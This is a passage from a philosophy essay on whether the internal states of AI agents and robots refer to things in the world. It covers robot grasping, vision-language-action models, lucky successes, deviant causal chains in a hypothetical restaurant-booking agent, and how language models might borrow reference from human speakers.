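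Sensors can show whether a robot is actually holding an object. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) collected about 800,000 real grasps from a group of robot arms, with nobody labelling them. A grasp counted as a success if the fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart, since something had to be keeping them open. Thin objects failed that test, so the robot also photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it was holding. If the pictures differed, it had been holding something. A hand that only hovered in front of an object would fail both tests.

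One check uses the fingers and the other uses the camera, but both test whether the gripper is holding an object, whatever that object is. A robot that learned only from these checks could have states about something being there to grip without having any about mugs.

Developers now also use learned models to judge whether a robot has succeeded. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model can verify success and suggest corrections. It identified key moments in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. Such a model can label far more attempts than people can, but it works from images, so it may be fooled in the same way as the people in OpenAI's experiment.

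### Does a body help a language model refer?

SayCan's language model is a good example of what Coelho Mollo and Millière call a model "bolted onto a robotic body". They think such a model gains no reference from the robot. The states of SayCan's model would be the same even if the robot had dropped every mug. They are equally doubtful that cameras provide reference, since a model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training favored representing more.

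Coelho Mollo and Millière think that recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) are different, because training connects what the model perceives with what it does and whether that works. On their view, at least some of a VLA's states persist because they help the model choose actions "that make the world come out a certain way". This is right about a VLA trained on its own attempts. For a VLA that only copies recorded demonstrations, the claim depends on an indirect connection to the world through the people who made the recordings. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this indirect connection, because they already accept it for chatbots, but then the copying VLA has no special advantage over a chatbot that people have trained to be accurate.

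Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem, thinks bodies matter much more. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a reply to an early version of their paper, he says that the word "apple" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle apples. His work on dictionaries suggests that most words don't need this, because someone who has directly grounded about 1,000 words could learn all the rest from definitions. But those 1,000 can't also be learned from definitions, or the learner would keep going from one definition to another without ever connecting words to things.

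Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that people often refer to things they have never handled. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk and think about it because they learned the word from others, who may have learned it the same way. On this view, a language model can also refer to things it has never handled, because it too learned its words from others.

Harnad replies that people understand what they hear about uranium because they have already grounded words like "metal" and "heavy" in their own experience. A blind person who learns about colours from sighted people likewise relies on their own experience of touch and hearing, not on the sighted people's experience. A language model has no experience of its own to start from. Harnad allows that a language model that was also an independent robot, able to learn to recognise and handle things, "would have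 a shot at it".

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Harnad asks what it would take for words to mean something *to* the system. His standard is a robot whose abilities match a person's over a lifetime, and a robot that can pick up only mugs falls far short of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether the system's internal states refer, which they separate from whether those states are tied to senses and movement. They have the better argument on that narrower question. Harnad's regress shows that words can't get their reference from other words alone, but fine-tuning for accuracy draws on more than words if the people who rate the answers check them against the world.

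But Harnad's test has its own advantage, because it depends on what a system can do now and not on how it came to do it. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that two types of robot, including the humanoid Apollo, could do tasks that developers had taught only to a third type. Apollo's first successful attempt at such a task passes Harnad's test for the objects involved. On the historical version, any content in the states that guided the attempt must come from a different robot's training. That seems acceptable if both robots use the same general method, but someone who thinks a body matters has to explain why another robot's body is enough.

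Current models can know about something in words but fail to recognise it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, both through written descriptions and by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

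The result shows that we can't assume a model uses the same state to talk about knives as it does to guide the gripper. Harnad could say that a model has only the words if it talks sensibly about knives but can't tell when it is holding one. That goes too far, since someone with poor eyesight might make the same mistake while thinking about knives perfectly well.

A different worry is that the theory gives content to too much. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, asks how their account differs for a PID controller, the simple device that keeps an oven or a motor at a set level. It computes

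output = K₁ × (present error) + K₂ × (total past error) + K₃ × (rate of change of error)

and engineers choose the three constants because they make it work. Its internal states guide successful behaviour, and people judge the success, as they do for a VLA.

A defender of the theory could accept that the controller has a very simple state about temperature. They could also require, as Dretske does, that a system be able to reach the same state in several ways, which an oven with one thermometer can't do. A VLA might meet that requirement if it can find a mug by sight or by the position of its fingers when they meet resistance. It may still represent something that doesn't match any human category. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems could have partly "alien" content, and M might be about a part that can be gripped, whether it belongs to a mug, a jug or a door handle.

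### Car parts in a factory

The clearest recent case of success with real objects comes from Google DeepMind. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a new vision-language-action (VLA) model in November. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reported that Apollo 2 humanoids using the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers 96 per cent of the time.

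The robots combined both designs, using a reasoning model to keep track of the job and a VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, to move the arms and hands. If the reasoning model has a state about which bracket comes next and the VLA has one about where that bracket is, the two states could get their content from quite different training.

The car can't be built unless the bracket is in the container, so on the dispositional version the robot's success is good evidence that some of its states are about brackets. It would be hard to succeed so often with states that didn't track where the brackets were. On the historical version, what the states are about depends on what trained them, and the reports give only part of that. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes the head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo, as saying that a few weeks of further training brought a large improvement and that performance fell only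 slightly on the real line. That suggests much of the training happened elsewhere. Google also used another model, Gemini 4 Argon, to generate simulated training data and analyse failures. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google said it used simulation partly because robots need a large amount of physical data.

Google didn't disclose how many trials the 96 per cent success rate was based on. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80 per cent, whereas 960 in 1,000 would put it between about 95 and 97 per cent. The rate also doesn't carry over to other objects. The same model succeeded 75 per cent of the time at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, up from 29 per cent for an earlier model, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

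The remaining 4 per cent might tell us more about the content of the robot's states than the 96 per cent. If the robot went back for a bracket that had slipped, that would count against the view that its states are only about having made the right movements.

### A simulated humanoid

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. It kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

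The criteria concern the state of the simulated room, not the model's report. A dish must rest in the dishwasher's rack with the robot's hands away from it, and a pot plant must receive at least 60 ml of water. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but across all the models only 5 of 90 attempts ended with the dish in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The test shows that a model can learn to control an unfamiliar body without any change to its weights. Whatever practice contributed is in the notes and code, so they are a good place to look for states that success and failure have shaped. Researchers could delete one note, or give the model another model's notes, and see which tasks it does worse on. Since the test involves no dishes or plants, it can't show that success with real objects gave any state its content, and the arguments about sandboxes apply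 to it.

The test also weakens the case for a simple link between physical training and skill. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that general-purpose language models ranked first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every model designed for robots. Performance also depends heavily on how a model connects to the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25 per cent of the time when it chose from preset movements using written descriptions. On a harder test, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time when it controlled the arms from camera images.

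On the historical version of the theory, the best robot controllers may not be the ones whose states are most clearly about the objects they handle. This is odd but not contradictory, because the theory does not imply that content from physical success makes a system more skilful than content from other sources.

### Is a grasp different in kind from an email?

A language model can move a robot the same way it sends an email. It outputs tokens, and other software turns them into signals that move the robot or send the email. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that robots may soon be one more tool that any agent can call.

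Robots seem to differ from software agents more in the feedback they receive than in how they act. The image of a raised mug is caused by the raised mug, whereas a booking confirmation arrives before the dinner takes place. The robot also gets the image while it can still respond to what it shows, and its next movement produces another image.

This kind of feedback affects how well models perform. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which researchers stopped telling a model how far each movement had missed its target. Its success rate at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent, and its average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. When they removed its record of earlier steps, it solved two of four block-placing layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same attempt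 to put it down.

But other agents can have these features too, and some robots may lack them. A camera in the restaurant's doorway would give the booking agent an image caused by the open door, and an email can bring a reply from its reader within a minute. A robot that learned only by copying may have had no feedback from its own grasps. A camera also doesn't settle the distal content problem, as the example of the simulated hand in front of its object shows.

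So the robot's chain is the same kind as the email's and differs only in its feedback. On the dispositional version, this difference doesn't affect what M is about, because the grasp depends on the mug whether or not anyone looks at the result. On the historical version, the feedback matters a good deal, but only when developers use it in training.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a case in which feedback on a physical action is delayed. Claude planned a route for a rover on Mars, where a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Earth. A wheel sinking into sand is as physical a failure as a dropped mug, but news of it takes minutes to arrive.

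## Success by luck or by the wrong route

So far, any dinner the party got has counted as a success, however it came about. But an agent can succeed by luck, when it acts on a false belief and gets the right result anyway. It can also succeed through a deviant causal chain, in which a state causes the intended result, but not in the way that makes the result the agent's achievement. Success semantics derives what beliefs are about from successes, so it needs a reason to exclude these cases.

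### Two mistakes that cancel out

*Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) gives the example of someone who thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five but catches it because their watch is an hour fast.

A booking agent could be lucky in the same way. Suppose the user is free on Friday and Saturday, and the restaurant is open only on Saturday that week. The agent has read an old web page and is in state B, which is false on the restaurant reading. But it also mistakes Saturday 12 December for a Friday. It books the 12th, the restaurant emails the date to the party, and they get their dinner.

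Ramsey's "if and only if" requires a belief's truth to be necessary for the action to be useful, but this booking could work without the restaurant being open on Friday. If we count this dinner, B's truth condition has to widen to "the restaurant is open on Friday, or it is open on Saturday and the agent has the calendar wrong by a day". Each new lucky success would add another "or", until B was true whenever things turned out well. The plastic ice cream raised the same problem for theories based on a belief's causes.

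We can't escape by dropping the word "necessary", because it was what kept the day of the week out of the chicken's belief.

The natural reply is that the dinner shouldn't count because it had nothing to do with B's being true. Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, illustrates this with a game show. Alison picks box X because she believes it contains a cheque for a million pounds, and it does. Callum picks box X for the same reason, but someone has secretly moved the cheque to box Y. A billionaire in the audience happens to love box X and gives Callum a million pounds for choosing it. Both get what they wanted by doing what they thought would get it, but only Callum's success is a coincidence.

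In an argument about the nature of truth, Gamester concludes that we need truth to explain successes like Alison's. A defender of success semantics can't simply borrow that explanation, because we would already have to know what makes a belief true in order to count only the successes that its truth explains. So the defender needs some other way to recognise luck.

### The climber and the expired hold

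The best-known deviant causal chain is Donald Davidson's, which Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum quote in *Action*. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused what he wanted, but he didn't let go intentionally.

Something similar could happen to an agent that has a ten-minute hold on a restaurant table. It finds a better restaurant and considers releasing the table. That leads it to compare the two restaurants for so long that the hold expires and the software releases the table automatically. The agent's desire to have the table released helped cause the release, but the agent didn't release it.

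A causal chain can also take an unintended route after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim. In the restaurant case, suppose the agent emails to ask for the window table. It has the right address but leaves out a letter of it when writing the tool call. The message reaches a stranger who knows the owners and forwards it to them, and the party gets the table.

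In the email case, all the agent's beliefs may be true, but we learn less about them from its success than it seems. For instance, the agent's belief about the address played no part in getting the message to the restaurant. If we counted the expired hold as a success, we would have to include "thinking it over takes more than ten minutes" among the conditions for the agent's beliefs to lead to success. Training that rewarded the result could make the agent slower without making it better at releasing tables.

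McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, argues that such matches between thought and result are flukes, because the detailed thought is too specific to be the cause. A pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle because the triangle is red, not because it is scarlet. Similarly, the thought of harming someone was enough to unnerve the climber, and other thoughts of that kind would have loosened his grip too. The table would also have been released if the agent had spent ten minutes on the wine list.

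### Making the result depend on the intention

Christopher Peacocke (1979) and John Bishop (1989), in their accounts of action, require what someone does to be sensitive to the intention behind it, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. The climber fails this test because, as Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum point out, he wouldn't have let go any differently if the rope had been stickier. The expired hold also fails, because the software would still have released all four seats if the agent had meant to release only two.

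The forwarded email partly passes, because the result depended on what the agent asked for. If the agent had asked for a table on the terrace, the restaurant would have received that request instead. But the email reached the restaurant only by luck. A message meant for the florist next door, with a similar mistake in the address, would probably never have reached the florist.

But sensitivity may not be enough. Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from the brain and stimulates the nerves so that the patient's arm moves exactly as intended. Peacocke thought the patient hadn't acted, and ruled out any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions. Bishop found cases where that seems too strict. If an assistant only holds together two wires that connect the patient's nerves, the movement still seems to be the patient's own.

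Bishop's solution was that the patient isn't in control of the arm's movement if information about it returns only to the neurophysiologist. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that the neurophysiologist could pass the information on to the patient. Mirrors and fake images could also give the patient feedback that matched the movement only by accident. Similarly, a booking tool could reply "table released" to every request without checking. The reply would be right whenever the release worked, but it would be the same when the release failed.

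These accounts are of limited use to success semantics, because they start with an intention whose content we already know. We can still use their test, which is to change a state and see whether the result changes with it. This shows whether the success depended on the details of the state, but not what those details mean.

### All the actions a belief could cause

Whyte (1997) and Dokic and Engel offered a repair for lucky successes that stays closer to the original principle. A single action based on a false belief may succeed, but all the actions that could follow from a belief will succeed only if it is true. The person with the fast watch catches the train despite being wrong about when it leaves, but if they tell a friend with an accurate watch that it leaves at five, the friend misses it.

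The agent's mistake would come out in the same way. Suppose it also uses B to tell a courier to deliver a parcel "on Friday". The courier's calendar is correct, so the courier finds the door locked. The widened condition, with the restaurant open on Saturday and the calendar a day out, makes the dinner succeed but not the delivery. "The restaurant is open on Friday" covers both, provided that the agent's other beliefs are true. (González de Prado Salas objects mainly to the other half of the principle, since a true belief can still lead to failure if there is an obstacle nobody knew about.)

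This works because the two mistakes cancel out in some actions but not in others. If every clock in a town were an hour fast, including the friend's watch, the belief about the train could keep working for everyone who lived there. The repair therefore depends on the agent using B in ways that don't all involve the same compensating mistake.

### What explains most past successes

Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, deals with luck by looking at history. The example is the dance with which a honeybee shows other bees where to find nectar. Bees that follow a dance might find nectar even though there is none at the place it indicates. They might come across some on the way, a strong wind might blow them onto it, or the owner of a bee trap at the spot might carry them to a good site. None of this affects what the dance means, even if some of the bees' ancestors found nectar by similar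 accidents.

The relevant explanation is the Normal one, a single explanation that covers most of the past successes that led selection to keep the dance. (The capital N distinguishes it from what usually happens, since a dance could fail most of the time.) In most cases where bees found nectar by following a dance, the nectar was where the dance indicated, according to a fixed rule. Similarly, if most of the bookings that shaped the agent led to dinners because the restaurants were open on the chosen dates, a few dinners that resulted from mistakes that cancelled each other out make no difference.

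Millikan also requires that whatever produces the states had a systematic way of making them match what they are about. Bees vary their dances with the position of the nectar, but not with where people with bee traps are. Nothing makes the agent more likely to enter B when its calendar mistake is about to cancel another mistake, so the coincidence can't become part of B's content. The same requirement explains why a dance isn't about the weather, although bees need reasonable weather to reach the nectar.

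Ruling out luck doesn't decide between the restaurant reading and the software reading, though. If an agent is scored only on confirmations, the dinners would be as irrelevant to what B is about as the trap owner's help.

Shea rules out flukes by requiring the outcome to be robust as well as reinforced. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so across a range of inputs and a range of external conditions that affect whether it can succeed. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder, for example, gets the nuts despite the wind, a thin branch and a collar meant to keep it out. An agent can book restaurant tables robustly by dealing with different websites, dates and party sizes. It can't do so through two mistakes that happened to cancel once, because a small change to either would spoil the result.

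### An agent that keeps trying

These repairs assume that success depends on getting something right. Suppose instead that the agent simply keeps trying. If the first restaurant turns out to be closed, it tries up to 20 others and phones each to check that there will be a table. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of working, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

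So even when B is false, the party gets dinner somewhere nearly nine times in ten.

Suppose an agent plans to book dinner for a group by trying another restaurant after each refusal, and the seventeenth has a table. This isn't a deviant causal chain, at least on accounts that require the result to come about as the agent planned. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* points out that such accounts need some leeway, because events never follow a plan in every detail. But Keil also doubts that anyone can intend a result to come about by any route at all, since that would remove the difference between what we do and what happens to us. The dinner is the agent's achievement if the seventeenth restaurant has a table, but not if the request crashes the restaurant's software and a manager who doesn't know about the plan offers the group a free meal as an apology.

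It is harder to say what B is about if the agent usually succeeds without it. On the view that looks at all possible actions, the answer depends on what we count as an action. If the whole search is one action, B makes little difference to whether the party eats. We could infer almost nothing about the beliefs of an agent that could retry everything until it worked. If each request is a separate action, the first succeeds only if the first restaurant is open, so B can keep the content we expected. But then getting a table at that restaurant has to be one of the agent's goals, if only as a step towards dinner.

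On Millikan's approach, we should ask why the agent still uses B. If developers deducted points for each attempt, B may have lasted because starting with an open restaurant saves time. B could then be about whether the restaurant is open. If they deducted nothing, B made no difference to the score, so no past successes would give it content. The state that mattered would be the one that ended the search, which we can express as "this one worked".

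Shea's examples support the same conclusion. A rubbery arm can get a peg into a hole by shaking indiscriminately, and a plant can get a seed into a gap in the forest by scattering seeds in all directions. The plant can still have a robust outcome function, because cues about the season affect when it scatters its seeds. A ball that shakes itself to the bottom of a crater has no such function, because it always shakes the same way. An agent that starts searching when a user asks for dinner is more like the plant than the ball. But just as the plant doesn't need a state about where the gap is, the agent may not need one about which restaurant is open.

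The sensitivity test also picks out the state that ends the search. Changing what makes the agent stop could send the party to a different restaurant, or to none, while changing B affects where the agent starts but usually not whether the party eats. But if the agent stops as soon as it reads "confirmed", we still have to ask whether that state is about tables or messages.

### A fault that corrects a mistake

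Luck is harder to rule out when it happens every time. Suppose the agent consistently misreads tables of opening hours by one day. When a restaurant opens on Friday, the agent enters a state, D, that makes it write Thursday's date in the tool call. But the booking tool converts time zones wrongly and adds a day, so the booking is for Friday. The restaurant emails the party the right date, and they get their dinner. If this happened throughout training, and developers scored the agent on whether the party got dinner, training would have reinforced D.

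D looks like a false belief that the restaurant is open on Thursday, whose error the faulty tool happens to correct. But D has a perfect record of getting people to the restaurant when it is open. The table shows what follows for D while the fault lasts and after a developer repairs the tool.

| Approach | While the fault lasts | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| All possible actions (Whyte, Dokic and Engel) | About Friday if D guides only bookings, less clear if it has other uses | About Thursday, so D is now false |
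| Normal explanation (Millikan) | About Friday, if most past successes involved the fault | Still about Friday, so D is true but the booking fails |
| Robust outcomes (Shea) | About Friday, because that explains the dinners | Still about Friday, until further learning changes it |
| Sensitivity (Peacocke, Bishop) | No answer, though the booking varies with the state | No answer, and the booking still varies with the state |

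Sensitivity accounts don't settle this case because the route is stable. If the restaurant had opened on Saturday, the agent would have written Friday's date and the tool would have booked Saturday. Unlike in the climber's slip, every change in the agent's state produces a matching change in the booking. Feedback may not expose the mistake either, because if the tool's reply repeats the date the agent wrote, the agent sees "Thursday" both times.

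The view that looks at all possible actions is harder to defend when D has other uses. Suppose D also leads the agent to tell a courier to come on Thursday. The dinner requires the restaurant to be open on Friday, and the delivery requires it to be open on Thursday. The only condition that guarantees both is that the restaurant is open on both days, which is a strange thing for D to mean.

A defender could avoid this strange content if the agent also believes that the tool books whatever date it receives. That belief is false, so the dinners result from two mistakes that cancel out, as with the watch, and D means that the restaurant is open on Thursday. But an agent might fill in the date only out of habit, with no belief about what the tool does with it. Then there is no second mistake, and the strange content remains unless the bookings and the messages to couriers come from different internal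 states.

On the historical approaches, the fault is one of the ordinary conditions under which D works, as reasonable weather is for bees. The dinners happen because the restaurant is open on the day after the date that D leads the agent to write. A similar thing happens in experiments Shea describes, in which people wore goggles that shifted everything they saw by 15 degrees. At first they missed objects they tried to touch, but after some practice the shifted image guided their hands to where the objects really were. When they took the goggles off, they missed in the opposite direction.

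The comparison isn't exact, because the people's movements adjusted to the goggles, whereas the agent's misreading and the tool's fault arose separately. This difference means the developers were lucky that the combination worked. It matters less for what D is about on a historical theory, because that depends on why D persisted, not on whether anyone could have expected the combination to work.

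A mixed history is harder to judge. Suppose D first contributed to 9,000 dinners on Thursdays, through a tool that worked properly. Then restaurants changed the layout of their websites, the agent began to misread them, and an update introduced the fault. Another 1,000 dinners followed, all on Fridays, and training reinforced D each time. If the majority of its successes determines what D is about, D is still about Thursday, and the last 1,000 dinners were lucky. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the theory on which only recent selection determines a thing's function, so that an emu's wings are no longer for flying. On those versions, D could already be about Friday. Neither approach gives an exact number of dinners needed to change what D is about.

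After a developer repairs the tool, the agent's next booking is for Thursday and the party finds the door locked. The dispositional version implies that the repair made the agent's belief D false, which seems strange because nothing in the agent has changed. But it seems just as strange to insist that D is still true when it keeps leading the agent to book parties into a closed restaurant. The historical version at least explains why the trouble began with the repair, while the dispositional version is more useful for deciding what to correct now.

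If the successes that count are dinners, the only dispute is whether D is about Thursday or Friday. Either way, D is about when the restaurant is open, so a reliable fault between the agent and the restaurant doesn't by itself make the agent's states about software.

Researchers could test this further by telling the agent that the tool used to add a day and no longer does. If the agent then wrote Friday's date, that would suggest it had kept track of Friday all along and had learned to allow for the fault. If it kept writing Thursday's date, it might believe that the restaurant is open on Thursday, or it might just have a habit that the new information didn't change. Asking it to arrange a delivery without the booking tool would help distinguish these two explanations.

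## When people carry out the agent's requests

A faulty booking tool changes every date in the same way, but a person who reads the agent's message can work out what it was probably meant to say. Suppose the agent messages the restaurant to ask for "the usual table" on Friday for a party of four. The manager knows that the party always sits at table 12 and puts a "reserved" sign there. The party gets the table it wanted, but it isn't clear whether the agent referred to table 12 or only the manager did.

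People also contributed to this success long before the agent sent the message, by writing the text from which it learned the words "usual" and "table". That text might give the agent's words reference even if none of its bookings ever worked. A booking might also work because of what the manager does, even if the agent's words refer to nothing.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Reference is deferential when a speaker relies on other people's use of a word to refer to something. Hilary Putnam gave the example of someone who can't tell an elm from a beech. When this person says "elm" they still mean elms, because others in the community can tell the trees apart. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to Richard Feynman without being able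 to tell him apart from other physicists.

Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts. He imagined a patient who believes that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the belief is false, and the patient accepts this when a doctor explains it. The patient had a false belief about arthritis, not a true one about some wider condition of his own. This matters for the booking agent because B is an internal state, not a word.

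None of these accounts requires the speaker to succeed at anything. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* describes Martha, who has heard only one thing about Barack Obama, a conspiracy theorist's claim that he was not born in the United States. When Martha repeats the claim or asks who Obama is, she is talking about Obama, although everything she believes about him is false. She has no past successes involving Obama, so a theory based only on her own successes could not explain how she refers to him.

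### Does a language model inherit reference?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also use their enriched uranium example to argue that someone can depend on others and still have content of their own. People who learned about uranium from a teacher needed the teacher, but their thoughts are now about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them that way. For a language model, though, Coelho Mollo and Millière require the right kind of training as well as this link through other people.

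*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) sets a weaker condition for reference. Suppose someone reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so the reader's new belief is false, but it is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's word "Peano" likewise refers to Peano if the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to him. Their answer to the case of the octopus on the telegraph cable, which seemed to have only the form of the signals, is that words already have a history of meaningful use when they reach a model.

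Belonging to the community may require an intention. Kripke said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference, because a borrower must intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be minimal, perhaps just to use the word for whatever its history in the community determines. They leave open whether models can have it.

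Koch argues that names in a model's output refer even if the model has no mental states, and so lacks the intention that Kripke requires. The purpose of Kripke's requirement is to keep new uses of a name in line with old ones. People do this by forming an intention when they first learn the name, and afterwards they only have to avoid deciding to use it for something else. In Koch's view, training keeps a model's uses in line instead, because it produces a system that uses words as the training texts do.

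This conclusion is about semantic reference, which is what a word refers to in the language, and not speaker's reference, which is what someone uses the word to pick out. If the agent types "table 21" by mistake when everything else it does concerns table 12, the words still refer to table 21. Koch's argument doesn't show what the agent's internal state is about.

Butlin connects success and reference by looking at what a system is for. A model that only predicts text needs states about words, but a chatbot that questions patients and recommends treatment succeeds only if it is right about their bodies. It would therefore need states about rashes, although it has never seen one. It could also share people's concepts by accepting correction. For example, the chatbot might call a mark on a patient's skin a "tattoo", and the patient might explain that it came from a marker pen. If the chatbot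 then stops using the word for such marks, it is deferring to people who know the word better.

The same test applies to the booking agent. Suppose it takes "the terrace" to mean the tables on the pavement, and the manager replies that the terrace is on the roof. An agent that defers to the manager would change its notes and send the next party to the roof. If it kept using the word for the pavement tables, it would have learned the word from people but would no longer be relying on them.

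### The designers' intentions, or nobody's

The article *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that Koch misdescribes training. It claims that a model uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, as someone might count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring about their content. The article relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence because the model can only repeat what others have published. The comparison with counting is also unfair because a model, unlike someone who only counts words, has to produce "Peano" where people would.

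The article argues that a model's words do refer, because its designers meant it to produce true and relevant sentences. It compares the model to a thermostat, which can display the correct temperature without having any intentions. It also describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them because of the arrangement the customer and the bank made, even though nobody is thinking of either man at the time.

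Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a problem for this view. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's output meant anything. Someone who holds a historical theory of content already accepts differences of this kind between identical models, so the objection won't persuade them. A more practical problem is that designers' intentions are too general. Nobody at the company that built the agent has heard of table 12, so their intentions alone can't make a message refer to that table rather than another.

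Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all these sources of reference. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, their intention determines whether they mean the animal or the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every use of a word needs such an intention, even if the speaker couldn't put it into words. They deny that language models have such intentions, because training teaches the models only how tokens go together. They say readers instead supply an "ersatz" meaning, as someone might read a sentence into an ant's trail, and they allow that this is often useful and can even lead to knowledge.

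Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey on a related question, in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The argument from ambiguity is partly persuasive for restaurants. If a town has two restaurants called the Anchor, the name alone doesn't determine which one the agent means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a model has only one vector for a name that many people share. This is true of the initial vector, but later layers change it based on context, so the two Anchors can end up with different vectors.

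Besides writing the name, a booking agent makes a tool call that contains an identifier for one restaurant, and it may send a courier to that restaurant's street and tell the guests which bus to take. If all these actions lead to the Anchor on the quay, they are good evidence that "the Anchor" refers to that restaurant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the identifier is just another string that someone has to interpret. But the booking service responds to the identifier in the same way however anyone interprets it.

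Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language whose sentences look like English sentences but have different meanings. A model trained on the community's texts would have the same weights and produce the same output as one trained on ours. They conclude that a model's output doesn't depend on what its training text means.

Suppose "Friday" means Monday in English*. The agent sends its usual message and the manager keeps a table for Monday. The party also asked for "Friday" in English*, so it arrives on Monday and gets its dinner. According to success semantics, B is about Monday in that community, because the bookings it causes succeed only if the restaurant is open on Monday. The agent's weights are the same as in our case, but B's content is different, partly because people respond differently to the agent's messages.

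### Who picked out table 12?

Suppose an employer tells an assistant to book "the usual table" for some clients, and that table is table 12. If the employer knows which table it is, the phrase is just a shorter way to refer to table 12. But the employer may know only that the clients have a usual table, and rely on the restaurant to remember which. The plan is just as good, and it doesn't succeed through a deviant causal chain, because the message was supposed to work by someone's understanding it. Still, the employer had no thought about table 12 in particular.

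If the agent's notes record that the party sat at table 12 on its last three visits, the agent may have a state about table 12. If the notes say only that the party likes its usual table, the agent's success in getting the manager to keep table 12 doesn't show that any of its states is about that table. If the party had switched to table 9 last year, the same state would have produced the same message, and the manager would have kept table 9. The agent's state is then about whichever table is the usual one, and the manager identifies it.

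It is also possible that the user wrote "the usual table" and the agent just copied the words. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) discusses a sign saying that dogs must be carried. The sign is a piece of metal that doesn't intend to communicate anything, but it represents what some person or group wanted to communicate. An agent that forwards a user's words unchanged may be like the sign. The comparison is less convincing for an agent that chooses its words to suit the reader, writing "the usual table" to this manager but "table 12, by the window" to a waiter who started yesterday.

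### Corrections, literal readings and questions

Suppose the agent asks for a table on "Friday 12 December", although the 12th is a Saturday. The manager remembers that the party always comes on Fridays and enters the 11th without mentioning the change. The dinner goes ahead, but that is weak evidence of what the agent believed about the date.

The manager's reading doesn't decide what the agent meant, because the manager was trying to find out which day the agent had in mind and could have got it wrong. If the agent had told the guests to come on Saturday, the manager's correction would have left them without a table. So to work out which day the agent meant, we should look at what else it did with the date.

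We can learn more about the agent when the person carrying out its request takes it literally. Suppose table 12 is by the window. The agent's notes say table 12, but it types "table 21", and a new waiter reserves table 21. If the agent learns where the party is sitting and asks the waiter to move them to the window, that suggests it was keeping track of table 12. If it treats the job as done, we have no reason to think it was.

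The waiter could also ask whether the party wants the window side or the kitchen side. Unlike the silent correction, this question makes success depend on information the agent has. The agent might guess one answer correctly, but it would have only a 1 in 32 chance of guessing five such answers correctly.

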